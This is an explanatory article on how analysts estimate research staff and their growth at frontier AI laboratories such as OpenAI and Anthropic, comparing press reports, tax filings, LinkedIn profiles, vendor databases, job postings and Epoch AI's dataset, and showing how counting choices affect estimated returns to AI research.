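# Estimating research staff at frontier AI laboratories

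## What is being counted, and where the numbers come from

A frontier AI laboratory is a company, or a division of a larger company, that trains some of the most capable AI models in the world. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta's AI division, and DeepSeek in China. These laboratories rarely publish how many researchers they employ, so outside analysts try to estimate how many people at each laboratory do AI research and how fast that number is growing. Usually they can find only the total number of people the company employs, which is often rounded and sometimes undated.

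Staff counts matter to researchers who ask whether AI progress could feed on itself, because they need to know the return to research, meaning how far algorithms improve when research effort doubles. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that under steady growth this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, which combines human researchers with the computing power they use. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses staff growth alone as the denominator. It puts efficiency growth at 0.92 a year and staff growth at 0.86 (both in logarithmic units, in which 0.86 corresponds to a little under 2.4× a year), which gives a return of 1.07. A return above 1 means that each doubling of research effort makes AI more than twice as efficient, and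 it is one of two conditions in Tadepalli's model for progress that keeps accelerating with no more people or chips. But Tadepalli allows for staff growth anywhere from about 1.9× to 3.2× a year. If efficiency growth stays at 0.92, the return is 1.44 at the slow end of that range and 0.80 at the fast end. Efficiency growth is the larger unknown in the model, but uncertainty about staff growth is enough by itself to put the return on either side of 1.

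### One company, counted four ways

Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 employees on 31 December. Of these, 250 mainly develop or test AI models and methods. Another 350 are engineers who build the company's products and keep its servers and data systems running. The other 400 sell, recruit, draft contracts, pay the bills and so on.

Headcount is the number of people a company or division employs on a stated date, whatever their work. Technical staff are its researchers and engineers, including the engineers who build products and infrastructure. Research staff are the employees whose main work is developing or testing AI models and methods. Research share is research staff divided by headcount. Here, headcount is 1,000, with 600 technical staff and 250 research staff, so the research share is 25%.

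Now suppose the company has a good year and spends the proceeds mostly on salespeople.

| Count | First year | Second year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 1,000 | 2,000 | 2× |
| Technical staff | 600 | 1,000 | 1.7× |
| Research staff | 250 | 400 | 1.6× |
| Research share | 25% | 20% | |

An analyst who knows only that the imaginary company's headcount doubled may assume that its research staff doubled too. This is the constant-share assumption, under which the research share of headcount does not change, so research staff grow as fast as headcount. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) make this assumption explicitly. Their headcounts for OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and DeepSeek do not separate research and engineering staff from operations and product staff, and they note that their results are unbiased if the ratio between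 the two groups stays constant. If the share is constant, an analyst can estimate growth without knowing whether it is 25% or 60%, but estimating the number of researchers requires the share itself. In the imaginary company the share changes, and a study that used headcount growth there would understate the return to research by about a third.

Real companies may be moving in the same direction. Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, found that sales and related jobs made up a growing share of openings at both Anthropic and OpenAI, though postings show the jobs a company wants to fill rather than its current staff. Cunningham and colleagues list the mismatch between employees and researchers as a weakness of the existing data, and ask laboratories to publish staff numbers by seniority, with researchers and engineers counted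 separately.

Researchers and engineers are hard to count separately, even from inside a laboratory. Anthropic explains on its recruitment page, *Join the team*, that research and engineering hires share the title "Member of Technical Staff" and that all of its papers have engineers among their authors. Counting job titles there gives, at best, the number of technical staff. Employee counts also miss research done outside the laboratories. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) use OpenAI's staff numbers as their measure of labour, but point out that OpenAI's work often builds on research by academics who are not on its payroll. They suspect that academic research grows more slowly than the laboratories do, in which case staff counts overstate the growth of the effort behind AI progress.

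### Statements, leaks and filings

The simplest source is a headcount that a company or one of its executives states publicly. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong that compiles headcounts from many sources, argues that such numbers are unlikely to be false, since a company that misleads investors risks a fraud suit, but that they can be very imprecise and that companies choose which ones to release. The usual problem is that the statement doesn't specify who was counted or when. An executive who mentions "about 2,000 people" may or may not be including contractors, and may be referring to last month or last quarter.

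Insider press reports come from journalists who have spoken to employees or investors, or who have seen internal documents. Late in 2023 The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that Anthropic had 300 people, up from 85 at the start of the year; OpenAI had 770, up from 375 in February; and the Canadian company Cohere had 275, up from 150 in January. Such a report is useful because it covers several companies at roughly the same date. Often, though, a headcount is only a detail in a story about something else. The figure of 770 for OpenAI also appeared in coverage of the attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman, when more than 700 of the 770 employees threatened to leave with him.

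Press figures almost always cover the whole company, and when they are wrong, it is usually because they are out of date. *OpenAI*, an organisation chart by Palazzolo that The Information keeps updated, gives a figure of "roughly 4,500 employees" on a page last updated on 16 July 2026. That update may have been about a new vice-president and left a months-old headcount unchanged. An analyst who enters 4,500 against July 2026 is guessing at the as-of date, the date that a count describes.

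Tax forms and company accounts are more exact, because organisations prepare them under legal rules and the numbers refer to a definite period. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and American nonprofits file a yearly tax return, Form 990. OpenAI's form for 2016 gives 52 as the "total number of individuals employed in calendar year 2016". Read literally, that includes anyone who left during the year, so it can exceed the number employed on any one day. The difference could be large in a company with high turnover.

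Accounts also report what a company spends on staff. Whitfill and Wu divided that spending by headcount to get average pay at DeepMind for 2014 to 2023 and at OpenAI for 2016 to 2018. Dividing spending by average pay instead gives a headcount, but any error in the pay estimate then carries over into the headcount. The main problem with filings is that each covers one legal entity, while a laboratory may spread its staff over several entities in several countries and move people between them. This is why OpenAI's nonprofit statements, which describe the company in its nonprofit period, are useful to Whitfill and Wu only up to 2018.

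A prospectus is the disclosure document that a company files before it sells shares to the public; in the United States the standard one is Form S-1. It is about the most dependable source for a headcount, because the company writes it and is liable for false statements. Few laboratories have produced one, since only companies preparing to go public have to. Anthropic now has, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites its amended Form S-1. Errors in using a prospectus to count researchers are likely to come from its categories. Companies commonly report people and spending under "research and development", an accounting heading that includes product engineers, so a headcount under that heading is closer to the number of technical staff than to the number of research staff.

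### Profiles and commercial databases

LinkedIn profiles, where employees name their employer, are another source of evidence. Anyone with access can count these profiles and see details that no filing contains, such as where people worked before. The Information used LinkedIn profiles to report that about 630 people who listed OpenAI as their current employer had once worked for Meta, roughly a fifth of OpenAI's some 3,000 employees.

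Profile counts can be too low or too high. Coverage, the fraction of a company's staff who appear in the source, is never complete, because some people keep no profile or leave the employer's name off it. Counts can also include former staff who haven't updated their pages and contractors who name the client as their employer. If 850 of the imaginary company's 1,000 employees have current profiles, and another 150 profiles belong to former staff and contractors, a search returns exactly 1,000. That total is correct only because the two errors cancel, and it will be wrong if either one changes.

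Schons, Bermejo and colleagues (2026) note in *How much technical talent is there?* that coverage also varies between countries, age groups and industries. They used LinkedIn to look for machine-learning researchers at consulting firms. LinkedIn's own sales and recruiting tool was current but allowed only simple filters and keyword searches. A copy of the data from the vendor Brightdata let them read whole profiles with language models, but it was not always current, and they had to leave out employers with more than 50,000 staff, a limit that would exclude Google. Identifying the researchers among the profiles introduces further errors. When Schons and colleagues tried their method on Anthropic, it produced a median estimate of 9 research staff in a company of 2,000. They call the result implausible and attribute it to using settings calibrated for consultancies and not reading the individual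 profiles in full.

Commercial databases such as PitchBook, RocketReach, LeadIQ and Revelio Labs sell headcounts for large numbers of companies. Tracxn is often listed with them, but *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* uses it for funding rounds, not staff. According to that paper, the vendors' methods can include scraping LinkedIn, surveying companies and reading the news, but the vendors do not publish the details. Their figures do appear more regularly than those in the press. PitchBook has a headcount for a company roughly every year, while a journalist may report one twice in three years, which is why Whitfill and Wu used PitchBook.

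The regularity of the numbers can make them look more reliable than they are. Revelio Labs' *How many employees does Anthropic have?* gives an exact headcount for each quarter, including 729 at the end of 2023 and 4,747 in the second quarter of 2026. The Information's figure for late 2023 was 300. The gap is wider for OpenAI, which Revelio Labs lists under more than one name. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 for June 2026 and classes the foundation as a financial services company. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 for December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500, and shows the workforce shrinking by nearly 15% in 2024, although OpenAI was hiring fast that year. The vendor's software evidently sorted profiles by whichever version of the company's name people typed in.

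A database may not overstate headcount by a steady proportion, so its growth rates may be wrong as well as its levels. For OpenAI, Revelio Labs has 2,811 people for 2023, about 3.7 times the press figure of 770, but its number for June 2026 is only 2.2 times Palazzolo's 4,500. Between 2023 and mid-2026, the company therefore grew about 3.6× according to the database and 5.8× according to the press.

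Headcount changes over shorter intervals can be even less reliable. On 28 April 2025, Clay's *OpenAI* (2025), a page from a sales-data vendor, showed 4,516 employees, down about 2,400 (34.84%) in a month. Six weeks later Clay showed 5,527. Clay probably changed how it collects or cleans its data, since OpenAI did not dismiss a third of its staff that spring and then start hiring them back.

*Trends in Economic Inputs to AI* reports the same general pattern, with market-research figures often above press figures, and its author does not know why. Vendors and journalists both have a commercial reason to be accurate, but Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned against the higher numbers for his own company. It therefore seems reasonable to prefer the press figures on levels, at least for OpenAI. Some of the post's sources gave only a year or a month, so its author placed yearly figures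 at 1 July and monthly ones at the start of the month, and found that different placements could change the estimated growth factor by as much as 0.4 (the difference between 2× and 2.4× a year).

### Epoch AI's dataset

Most studies use a dataset kept by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, rather than assembling all this from scratch. Epoch AI launched the dataset on 30 September 2025 with *Introducing the AI Companies Data Hub* (2025). It covers revenue, funding, computing costs and product usage as well as staff. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) offered a broader public alternative, with research, patenting and hiring indicators for hundreds of companies, but archived it in May 2026 and will not update it again, according to ETO's *Documentation*.

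Each staff record in Epoch AI's dataset is one number from one occasion, with a link to its source and usually a note or quotation in support. Epoch AI's *AI Companies Documentation* (2025) sorts the records into four types:

- Full company: full-time, permanent staff of the entire company.
- Full AI division: full-time, permanent staff of the main AI division, where the company also has other lines of business.
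- Division or role: staff in one part of a company, or in one kind of job.
- Contractors: part-time or non-permanent workers, such as people who label training data.

None of these categories is specifically for research staff. If a laboratory discloses how many researchers it has, the number goes under "division or role", as would a count of a sales office or a safety team, and the user has to read the note to find out which group was counted.

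Each record has fields for an as-of date, when the headcount applied, and a report date, when the source was published. The difference matters at a fast-growing company. If headcount doubles every year, a figure that is six months old at publication is already about 30% too low. The two dates are easy to confuse, even in the documentation's own example. It lists both as 31 December 2016 for the Form 990 count of 52 people at OpenAI, but a form covering all of 2016 cannot have been published before the year ended.

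Each figure has one of three confidence grades. "Confident" means a specific figure from a primary or official source, "likely" means a credible secondary source, such as a news report based on insiders, and "uncertain" means a weaker source or a claim that is in significant doubt. The grade applies only to the figure as stated, so a company's own statement that it employs 2,000 people can rank as "confident" even if the number of researchers among them is unknown.

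Epoch AI used public reports rather than proprietary databases because it wanted a free resource whose sources anyone could check. As a result, its staff data are sparse. In September 2025 the documentation listed 40 staff records, in a dataset of seven companies. By early December 2026 there were 51, of which 50 contained a number, and the dataset had grown to eleven companies. That is fewer than five staff records per company on average, and only five of the 51 cite a second source. Epoch AI keeps four of them out of its main graph, which it usually does when a figure is not comparable with the rest. The number of records that name a particular division stayed at 16, so the net effect of fourteen months of additions was more whole-company totals and no more information on who does what inside the companies. The dataset's component files are also updated at different times, so a recent update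 to the dataset does not mean that its staff counts are recent. In the autumn of 2026 the files on offer had update dates from 13 July to 23 October.

Epoch AI warns users not to treat individual data points as completely reliable. It tries to count full-time, permanent staff but says its sources do not measure this consistently. It also urges care when comparing a division with a whole company. The graph shows only Google DeepMind for Google, but all employees for OpenAI. Many OpenAI employees work in support roles, while the people who do the same jobs for Google DeepMind may work elsewhere in Google and not be counted, which makes OpenAI look larger than Google DeepMind for the same amount of research. Counting only an AI division can also leave out people who work on AI research or products elsewhere in the parent company, which makes Google's AI effort look smaller than it is.

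Outsourcing causes a similar problem when comparing companies that only do AI. Laboratories can employ people to write and grade training examples, or pay another firm to do it. In March 2026 Denain and Hutcheson counted 27 open roles of this kind at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and no dedicated ones at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, which tend to outsource the work or keep the hiring less visible. If xAI hires these people as permanent staff, its headcount includes them, while a rival that outsources the same work leaves them out of its own.

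## Separating research staff from engineering, product and operations staff

xAI's graders are easy to leave out of a count of researchers, but other employees are harder to place. To get from headcount to research staff, an analyst has to sort people by what they do all day, and usually has little more to go on than a job title.

### What job titles leave open

Anthropic gives researchers and engineers the same title because it sees little distinction between them. In an older version of its recruitment page, it wrote that the historical boundary between the two jobs "has dissolved". On another recruitment page, *Shape how AI meets the world*, it advises people with an engineering background to apply as engineers, since they will do better in the interviews and have as much say in the company's direction as anyone else. Engineers are often the first authors of its papers. Whether an employee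 counts as an engineer or a researcher may therefore depend on which interview suited them.

More specific titles are of limited help. The title "research engineer" combines both kinds of work, and the job board Jobera carried an Anthropic vacancy for a "Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Pre-training" (pre-training is the first and largest stage of training a language model). Keyword searches can also misclassify jobs. Anthropic's *Join our team* lists vacancies for a "Communications Manager, Research" and a "TPU Kernel Engineer", who writes the low-level code that runs AI models on Google's TPU chips. A search for "research" would find the communications manager and miss the engineer.

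Defining research staff by their main work (developing or testing models and methods) makes some vacancies easy to classify, but others require facts that job advertisements don't contain. On hotfix.jobs, another job board, Anthropic sought a database engineer whose systems would support both millions of users and frontier AI research. Researchers will depend on this person, but the main work is building databases, so the engineer belongs to the technical staff and not to the research staff. The TPU kernel engineer is harder to classify. Faster code makes it cheaper both to train models and to serve customers, and a faster way to train is arguably a new method. Classifying this job would require knowing how the engineer's time is divided between training and serving, which people don't list on LinkedIn.

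Axios' *Help wanted* (2026) reports that Anthropic hires experts in sensitive fields to stress-test its models before release. Testing models is a large part of their job, so they probably count as research staff, even if they have never trained one. OpenAI's advertised post in "Agent Post-Training, Connectors Research" probably counts too, because the work is training a model, even though the aim is a product feature. Post-training is the further training that shapes a model's behaviour after pre-training, and connectors link ChatGPT to other services. OpenAI advertises for an AI deployment engineer on the same page, but that role doesn't count because it involves helping customers use finished models.

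Anthropic's *Data Operations Manager* vacancy, which the company lists under "AI Research & Engineering", is perhaps the hardest case. The manager designs data strategies with researchers, deals with outside vendors and runs the data pipeline from requirements to production. Training data is part of developing a model, but the daily work looks like operations. It seems better to exclude this manager, because a rule that included the job would make it hard to exclude xAI's graders.

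*Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a different definition. CSET's researchers had experts label a set of job postings, then trained a text classifier to find similar ones. Their definition covers the engineering work needed to design, train, fine-tune, scale or deploy a model, and non-technical staff, such as project managers, who contribute directly. At a laboratory it would include the data operations manager and probably the database engineer, so the count would be closer to the number of technical staff than to the number of research staff.

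The choice of definition can affect the estimate more than any counting error. The imaginary company of 1,000 people in the previous section had 250 research staff and 350 product and infrastructure engineers. If 100 of those engineers keep the training clusters running and an analyst counts them as research staff, the research share rises from 25% to 35%.

### From profiles to a number

Once an analyst has chosen a definition, LinkedIn or a vendor's copy of its data offers a way to apply it to thousands of people:

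1. Collect every profile that names the company as an employer, allowing for variations in the name.
2. Keep the people who worked there on the as-of date, going by the start and end dates they give.
3. Label each of these profiles as research or not, from the title and description, using keywords or a language model.
4. Check a random sample by hand, drawn from the rejected profiles as well as the accepted ones.
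5. Correct the total for the errors that the check turned up and for staff who have no profile.

The check provides two numbers. Precision is the fraction of profiles labelled as research that belong to real research staff. Someone who left the company last year, or never worked there, counts against precision just as a salesperson does. Recall is the fraction of research staff with a profile whom the labelling rule finds. The correction also needs coverage, which here means the fraction of the company's research staff who have a profile at all. Then:

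research staff = labelled profiles × precision ÷ (recall × coverage)

Suppose the rule labels 1,200 profiles as research, with a precision of 0.7, a recall of 0.8 and a coverage of 0.85. Multiplying 1,200 by 0.7 removes the false labels and leaves 840 real research staff. These are 80% of the research staff with profiles, so 840 ÷ 0.8 = 1,050 research staff have profiles. Since 15% of research staff have no profile, the total is 1,050 ÷ 0.85, or about 1,235.

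The reliability of the 1,235 estimate depends on the hand check. If the analyst looked at 200 labelled profiles and found 140 real researchers, the sampling error would be about six percentage points either side of 0.7, so research staff could number anywhere from about 1,120 to 1,350. Vague titles add more uncertainty. If 110 of the 200 people clearly do research, 30 clearly don't, and the other 60 are members of technical staff who have written nothing about their work, precision could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.85, and the total anywhere from about 970 to 1,500. Checking more profiles would reduce the sampling error but not the uncertainty from vague titles.

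Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because the analyst has to look for missed researchers among everyone the rule rejected. Estimates of coverage are often close to guesses. Dividing the number of current profiles by a known headcount gives a company-wide average, but salespeople have more reason to keep a LinkedIn page than researchers do. If only 70% of research staff have a page, the same 1,050 people imply a total of 1,500.

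### A trial on 3 million consultants

Schons and colleagues used a version of this method on a very large scale to estimate how many people at IT consultancies could do technical work on AI safety. Between June and August 2025 they gathered names of firms from business databases, conference papers, web searches and personal contacts, screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. LinkedIn listed about 3.27 million employees at these firms. Most of the firms had fewer than 100 staff, but a few very large ones, such as Accenture and Tata Consultancy Services, employed most of the people.

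Schons and colleagues looked for people with particular skills rather than a particular job. Someone qualified if they could train a model like GPT-2 from scratch, turn a written method into working code, work out why a training run had failed, follow research papers and communicate clearly. To get enough positive examples, they combined staff from consultancies with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several small AI safety organisations. Two reviewers independently rated 585 LinkedIn profiles against this definition and accepted 153.

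They then tested automatic ways of making the same judgement and kept six. Three were keyword searches for terms such as "machine learning", some of which added terms such as "research scientist" or excluded terms such as "customer" and "certificate". The other three used language models to process about 250,000 whole profiles, with instructions to reject people who mainly used ready-made models, maintained machine-learning systems or tuned hardware. Those instructions would rule out the TPU kernel engineer.

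None of the six did well alone. The narrowest keyword search found 46 of the 153 qualified people and wrongly accepted 8 of the other 432. GPT-5 mini found 111 but wrongly accepted 57. Schons and colleagues combined all six in a statistical model that weights each one by its performance on the test profiles and accounts for their tendency to make the same mistakes. The combined model found 79% of the qualified people and correctly rejected 93% of the unqualified. Those scores may be somewhat too high, because the keywords were drawn from 421 of the 585 test profiles.

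The final estimate was 1,121 qualified people, with an 80% interval from 252 to 3,165. The interval excluded zero at 81 firms, which accounted for 890 of the total. The method found nobody at 126 firms. Schons and colleagues also gave eight firms a three-day research task, and five earned at least a conditional recommendation. The task results are decent evidence that some consultancies have such people, though they can't confirm how many.

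Such a wide interval is to be expected. If the method wrongly accepts 7% of unqualified people, it will produce about 240,000 false labels among 3.27 million consultants, nearly all of whom are unqualified. To account for this, the statistical model starts from a prior, an assumption made before looking at the profiles about how common qualified people are. Schons and colleagues set the prior's average at 10% for firms with fewer than 100 staff, 5% for those with up to 1,000, 1% for those with up to 10,000 and 0.1% for anything larger.

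Those assumptions are reasonable for consultancies, but researchers make up a far larger share of staff at a frontier laboratory. This difference affects precision as well as the total. With the recall and rejection rates above, precision would be about 10% at a company where 1% of staff are researchers and about 88% at one where 40% are. An analyst therefore can't apply precision measured at a consultancy to a laboratory, even if the labelling rule is the same.

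Schons and colleagues did run their method on AI companies, as a check:

| Company | Staff on LinkedIn | Accepted by each labeller | Final estimate (80% interval) | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 6,500 | 801–1,900 | 237 (166–414) | 3.7% |
| OpenAI | 6,500 | 175–845 | 96 (61–173) | 1.5% |
| xAI | 3,000 | 42–223 | 31 (17–59) | 1.0% |
| Anthropic | 2,000 | 76–276 (keywords only) | 9 (1–26) | 0.5% |
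| Mistral AI | 440 | 32–100 | 27 (12–57) | 6.1% |
| Thinking Machines Lab | 67 | 12–22 (keywords only) | 0 (0–0) | 0% |

The prior seems to have largely determined many of these results. The estimated share of researchers at Mistral AI, a French laboratory, is four times OpenAI's, although even the most inclusive labeller classified only 23% of Mistral's staff as researchers, compared with 13% of OpenAI's. Because Mistral has fewer than 1,000 employees, the prior for its share of researchers was five times OpenAI's.

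To avoid results like Anthropic's, Schons and colleagues suggest using priors meant for laboratories or having language models read every profile in full. Reading every profile wouldn't be enough by itself. All three language models assessed OpenAI's staff, and the final estimate was still 96, well below the 175 people the narrowest keyword search accepted. Schons and colleagues treat OpenAI as a success for the method because it scored far above companies like Crocs and Patagonia. That is a fair test of whether the method can distinguish AI companies from other companies, but 96 is hardly believable as a count of OpenAI's research staff.

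The error rates from the test profiles may not have suited OpenAI either. GPT-5 mini wrongly accepted 13% of unqualified people in the test. At that rate it would have accepted about 860 of 6,500 OpenAI profiles even if the company had employed no researchers at all, yet it accepted only 454. A calculation that relies on the tested rate will treat nearly all of those 454 as mistakes. (The language models worked from a vendor's copy of LinkedIn, which may have held fewer OpenAI profiles than LinkedIn itself, so the mismatch could be smaller than it looks.)

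Many of the 6,500 people who named OpenAI as their employer in August 2025 probably didn't work there, or weren't permanent staff, since Palazzolo's chart showed roughly 4,500 OpenAI employees eleven months later. The hand check has to identify these people too.

To use the method on a secretive laboratory, an analyst would need a new prior and a new set of test profiles drawn from laboratories. The labelling rule would have to be based on what people do now instead of what they are able to do. The existing rule would include a former researcher who now runs a sales team and exclude a biologist who spends every day testing a model for dangerous knowledge. The hardest problem would be profiles that contain only the company's name and "Member of Technical Staff", because a human reviewer can't classify those any better than a language model can. Schons and colleagues suggest linking profiles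 to papers and public code, which could identify some of these people, but this will find fewer researchers at laboratories that publish less.

### Breakdowns from data vendors

Vendors of workforce data sort employees by function for thousands of companies. Revelio Labs divides Anthropic's staff in June 2026 into three groups: 1,724 people in sales and marketing, 1,637 in finance and operations, and 1,383 in engineering. None of the groups is for research, so the researchers must be included in these three, and Revelio Labs doesn't explain on the page how it assigns people to them.

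Revelio Labs' estimate that engineers make up 29% of Anthropic's employees is far off the company's own figure. Technical teams make up 56% of employees, according to IT之家's *Anthropic报告：AI重塑公司用工结构，初级技术岗招聘明显收缩* (2026), a Chinese news report on Anthropic's internal workforce study, *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026).

False profiles outside North America can explain only part of the gap. Revelio Labs places 133 Anthropic employees in sub-Saharan Africa, at a median salary of $14,000, and only 88 in East Asia. Denain and Hutcheson found Anthropic recruiting salespeople in Japan and South Korea and none in Africa, so many of the 133 may be contractors or people with no connection to the company. But even if every profile outside North America were false and all 1,383 engineers worked inside it, engineers would be only 40% of the 3,501 people there.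 Revelio Labs must also be classifying many technical staff as sales or operations, or counting many false profiles in North America.

A finer breakdown isn't necessarily more useful. besthub.dev's *What Types of Engineers Anthropic Hires* sorts the résumés of 1,680 Anthropic engineers by job title, with 40.4% in infrastructure, 28.3% in machine learning, 23.9% in backend services, and about 20% each in distributed systems, databases and security. These six categories alone total roughly 150%, so many people must appear in more than one. The machine-learning figure can't serve as a research share, because a machine-learning engineer may train new models or keep old ones available to customers. Only 3.3% are listed under reinforcement learning, a major part of how laboratories now train their models, which suggests that a lot of research can't be identified from job titles.

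### Vacancies as evidence

Job postings have an advantage over profiles because the company writes them and usually describes the work. Denain and Hutcheson categorized several laboratories' open roles for Epoch AI in early March 2026. Research made up 12% of open roles at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI. Go-to-market roles (sales and the jobs that support it) were the largest category at both companies. Over the previous year, their share had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI.

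These percentages are based on a small number of research vacancies. Denain and Hutcheson counted 21 openings in OpenAI's chip programme and put them at 3% of the company's total. That implies around 700 open roles, with only about 50 in research, so a few new listings could move the research figure by a percentage point.

Sorting openings into categories also takes judgement, as it does with profiles. The go-to-market figures include technical staff who help customers use AI, such as solutions architects and forward deployed engineers, who work closely with a client to get the product running. These adoption roles rose from 5% to 11% of all openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. An analyst who followed the job titles and counted them as engineers would get a go-to-market share of 20% at Anthropic and 11% at OpenAI. The boundary of research is also unclear. OpenAI was advertising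 for a research engineer to make models run on a planned consumer device, a role that could reasonably be counted as either research or hardware.

The comparison doesn't work for Google DeepMind. Google's sales organisation sells DeepMind's models, so DeepMind advertises few sales jobs. That alone will make research look like a larger part of its hiring.

Even a perfect classification of vacancies would not show whom a company hires. As Denain and Hutcheson point out, one listing for a research engineer may lead to one hire, ten or none. Some vacancies replace people who have left, so filling them does not add to the total staff. Other hires never appear in the listings. *Method & limitations*, the notes to a small set of job advertisements, cites senior people and those who come through personal networks. If laboratories recruit well-known researchers directly, postings will understate research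 hiring, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

Revelio Labs counted 2,367 new Anthropic job postings in 2025 and put the company's growth at 1,793 people, or about 1.3 postings for each person added. In the first half of 2026 it counted 2,532 postings and growth of 1,613, or about 1.6 postings per person. The headcounts have the faults already described, but the change in the ratio suggests that postings can't be reliably converted into staff numbers at a fixed rate.

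Counting vacancies on a single day also overrepresents jobs that take a long time to fill. Say a company hires ten researchers and ten salespeople every month, and research vacancies stay open for 20 days and sales vacancies for 60. On a typical day its careers page will list about seven research openings and twenty sales openings, so research will make up about a quarter of the vacancies even though it is half of the hiring.

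Epoch AI now collects data that could correct for this. Its *Leading AI companies* includes Frontier Lab Hiring, a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job postings, last updated on 25 November 2026. With daily records, an analyst can count the vacancies that open over a year, instead of those open on one day in March, and can see how long each type stays up. The archive could also show whether the move towards sales jobs has continued since the spring. It can't show whether a vacancy was filled or the company stopped looking, and it covers only two laboratories. *What we learned from 1604 Chinese AI job postings*, also from Epoch AI, covers Chinese companies but uses vacancies mostly as clues to business strategy and data-centre plans.

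### How hiring dilutes the research share

Vacancies are poor evidence about current staff, but they give some indication of whether the research share is rising or falling. If researchers make up a smaller proportion of a company's new employees than of its existing ones, the share falls, even if the research teams keep growing.

A company with 1,000 staff, 40% of whom do research, has 400 research staff. If it hires another 1,000 people and only 10% of them do research, it will have 500 research staff out of 2,000, or 25%. Its headcount will have doubled while its research staff grew by a quarter. If it keeps hiring at the same mix, its research share will continue to fall towards 10%, quickly at first and then more slowly.

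*The Evolving AI Workforce* (2025) found a significant shift towards non-technical roles at 19 AI companies between 2023 and 2025, especially in sales, operations and strategy. IT之家 reports that technical teams at Anthropic fell from 61% to 56% of employees. Anthropic attributes the fall partly to the natural growth of business functions as a company gets bigger, and partly to coding tools that let non-technical employees build software for themselves.

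A fall of five percentage points is small for a company growing so fast. 腾讯科技's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, another Chinese report on the study, says Anthropic tripled in size over the past year while its number of technical jobs continued to rise. If the fall and the tripling cover the same period, technical staff grew about 2.75× and made up a little over half of the net new staff. The constant-share assumption would then have overstated technical staff growth by only about 9%.

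The research share may have fallen more than the technical share, because research could be shrinking as a part of the technical staff. Suppose that Anthropic began with 61% technical staff, that about half of them (30% of all employees) did research, and that research made up 12% of the people it added, the same as its share of vacancies in March. If the company tripled in size and its technical share fell to the reported 56%, research would make up 18% of its staff and other technical work 38%. Research staff would have grown 1.8×, compared with 2.75× for technical staff as a whole.

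The 30% is invented, and 12% of vacancies may not mean 12% of hires, so this is only one possibility. But some evidence suggests that research hiring has slowed. 腾讯科技 reports that in an internal survey in April 2026, about a third of Anthropic's machine-learning managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI, compared with a fifth of its software-engineering managers.

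## OpenAI: tax forms, press reports and a hiring plan

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a small nonprofit and had about 4,500 employees by March 2026. No single source covers the whole period. Tax forms are useful for the first three years, and after that most of the numbers come from insiders who spoke to journalists.

### The nonprofit's tax forms

OpenAI's Form 990 for 2016 lists 52 individuals employed during the year. On its 2020 Form 990, the same line refers to the employees reported on Form W-3, the summary that American employers file with their yearly wage statements. An employer has to issue a wage statement to everyone it paid that year, including summer interns and people who left in January. A company that started the year with 40 employees, hired 40 more and lost 10 would therefore report 80, although it had 70 employees in December and averaged about 55 over the year.

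Many of OpenAI's 52 employees probably worked there for only part of 2016. Only 16 received more than $100,000, according to Siviq, a site that republishes nonprofits' tax data. The eight paid people named on the form received about $4.1 million of the $6.7 million in wages, which leaves an average of about $58,000 for the other 44. A full-time AI researcher in San Francisco earned far more than that, so the 44 probably included interns, part-timers and people who joined late in the year. The late joiners would still have been there in December, but the interns would not, so OpenAI probably ended the year with somewhat fewer than 52 people.

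OpenAI's tax form for 2018 lists 113 employees, according to Siviq's *Openai Foundation Fka Openai Inc*. When OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019, it said the arm employed around 100 people. Interns and people who left during the year could easily account for a difference of about a dozen, though "around 100" could also mean 95 or 110.

From 2019 the forms are no longer useful for counting staff, because the staff moved to the for-profit arm. ProPublica's *Openai Inc*, which collects the nonprofit's filings, shows the move in individual pay. Ilya Sutskever, the research director, received $175,000 from the nonprofit in 2018, but in 2020 he received nothing from it and $298,372 from related organisations. The nonprofit reported 11 employees for 2020, down from an earlier 113, and one for 2024. The fall does not mean that OpenAI as a whole was shrinking. For 2020,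 the nonprofit listed GPT-3 among its accomplishments "through its control of OpenAI, L.P."

Recent accounts exist for OpenAI's British subsidiary, but they cover only a small part of the company. Ingham (2026), in *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*, reports an average of 110 staff and total staff costs of £258 million, mostly salaries and share awards. At a growing company, an average understates the number employed at the end of the year, while the American tax count overstates it. Estimating headcount by dividing the staff costs by a guessed average of £300,000 per person would give 860 people instead of 110.

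### From press reports to a plan for 8,000

The next usable number comes from *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, a post that an OpenAI employee wrote in August 2022 and Sam Altman reviewed in draft. It puts the number of researchers at roughly 145, "around half the organization", which implies a total staff of about 290, or between about 265 and 320 if "around half" means 45% to 55%.

The Information's figures of 375 for February 2023 and 770 for late that year fit well with this. The 770 also appeared in coverage of the attempt to remove Altman, which dates it to November. But both reports of 770 could have come from the same internal number, so the second may not be an independent check on the first.

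The Information reported that OpenAI had about 3,000 employees in 2025. *OpenAI — Safety Researchers*, a machine-written page on Longterm Wiki, refers to a report that about 1,000 people, a third of the staff, received retention bonuses, which implies a similar total. The page is a lead to follow up rather than a second source, and neither figure has an exact date.

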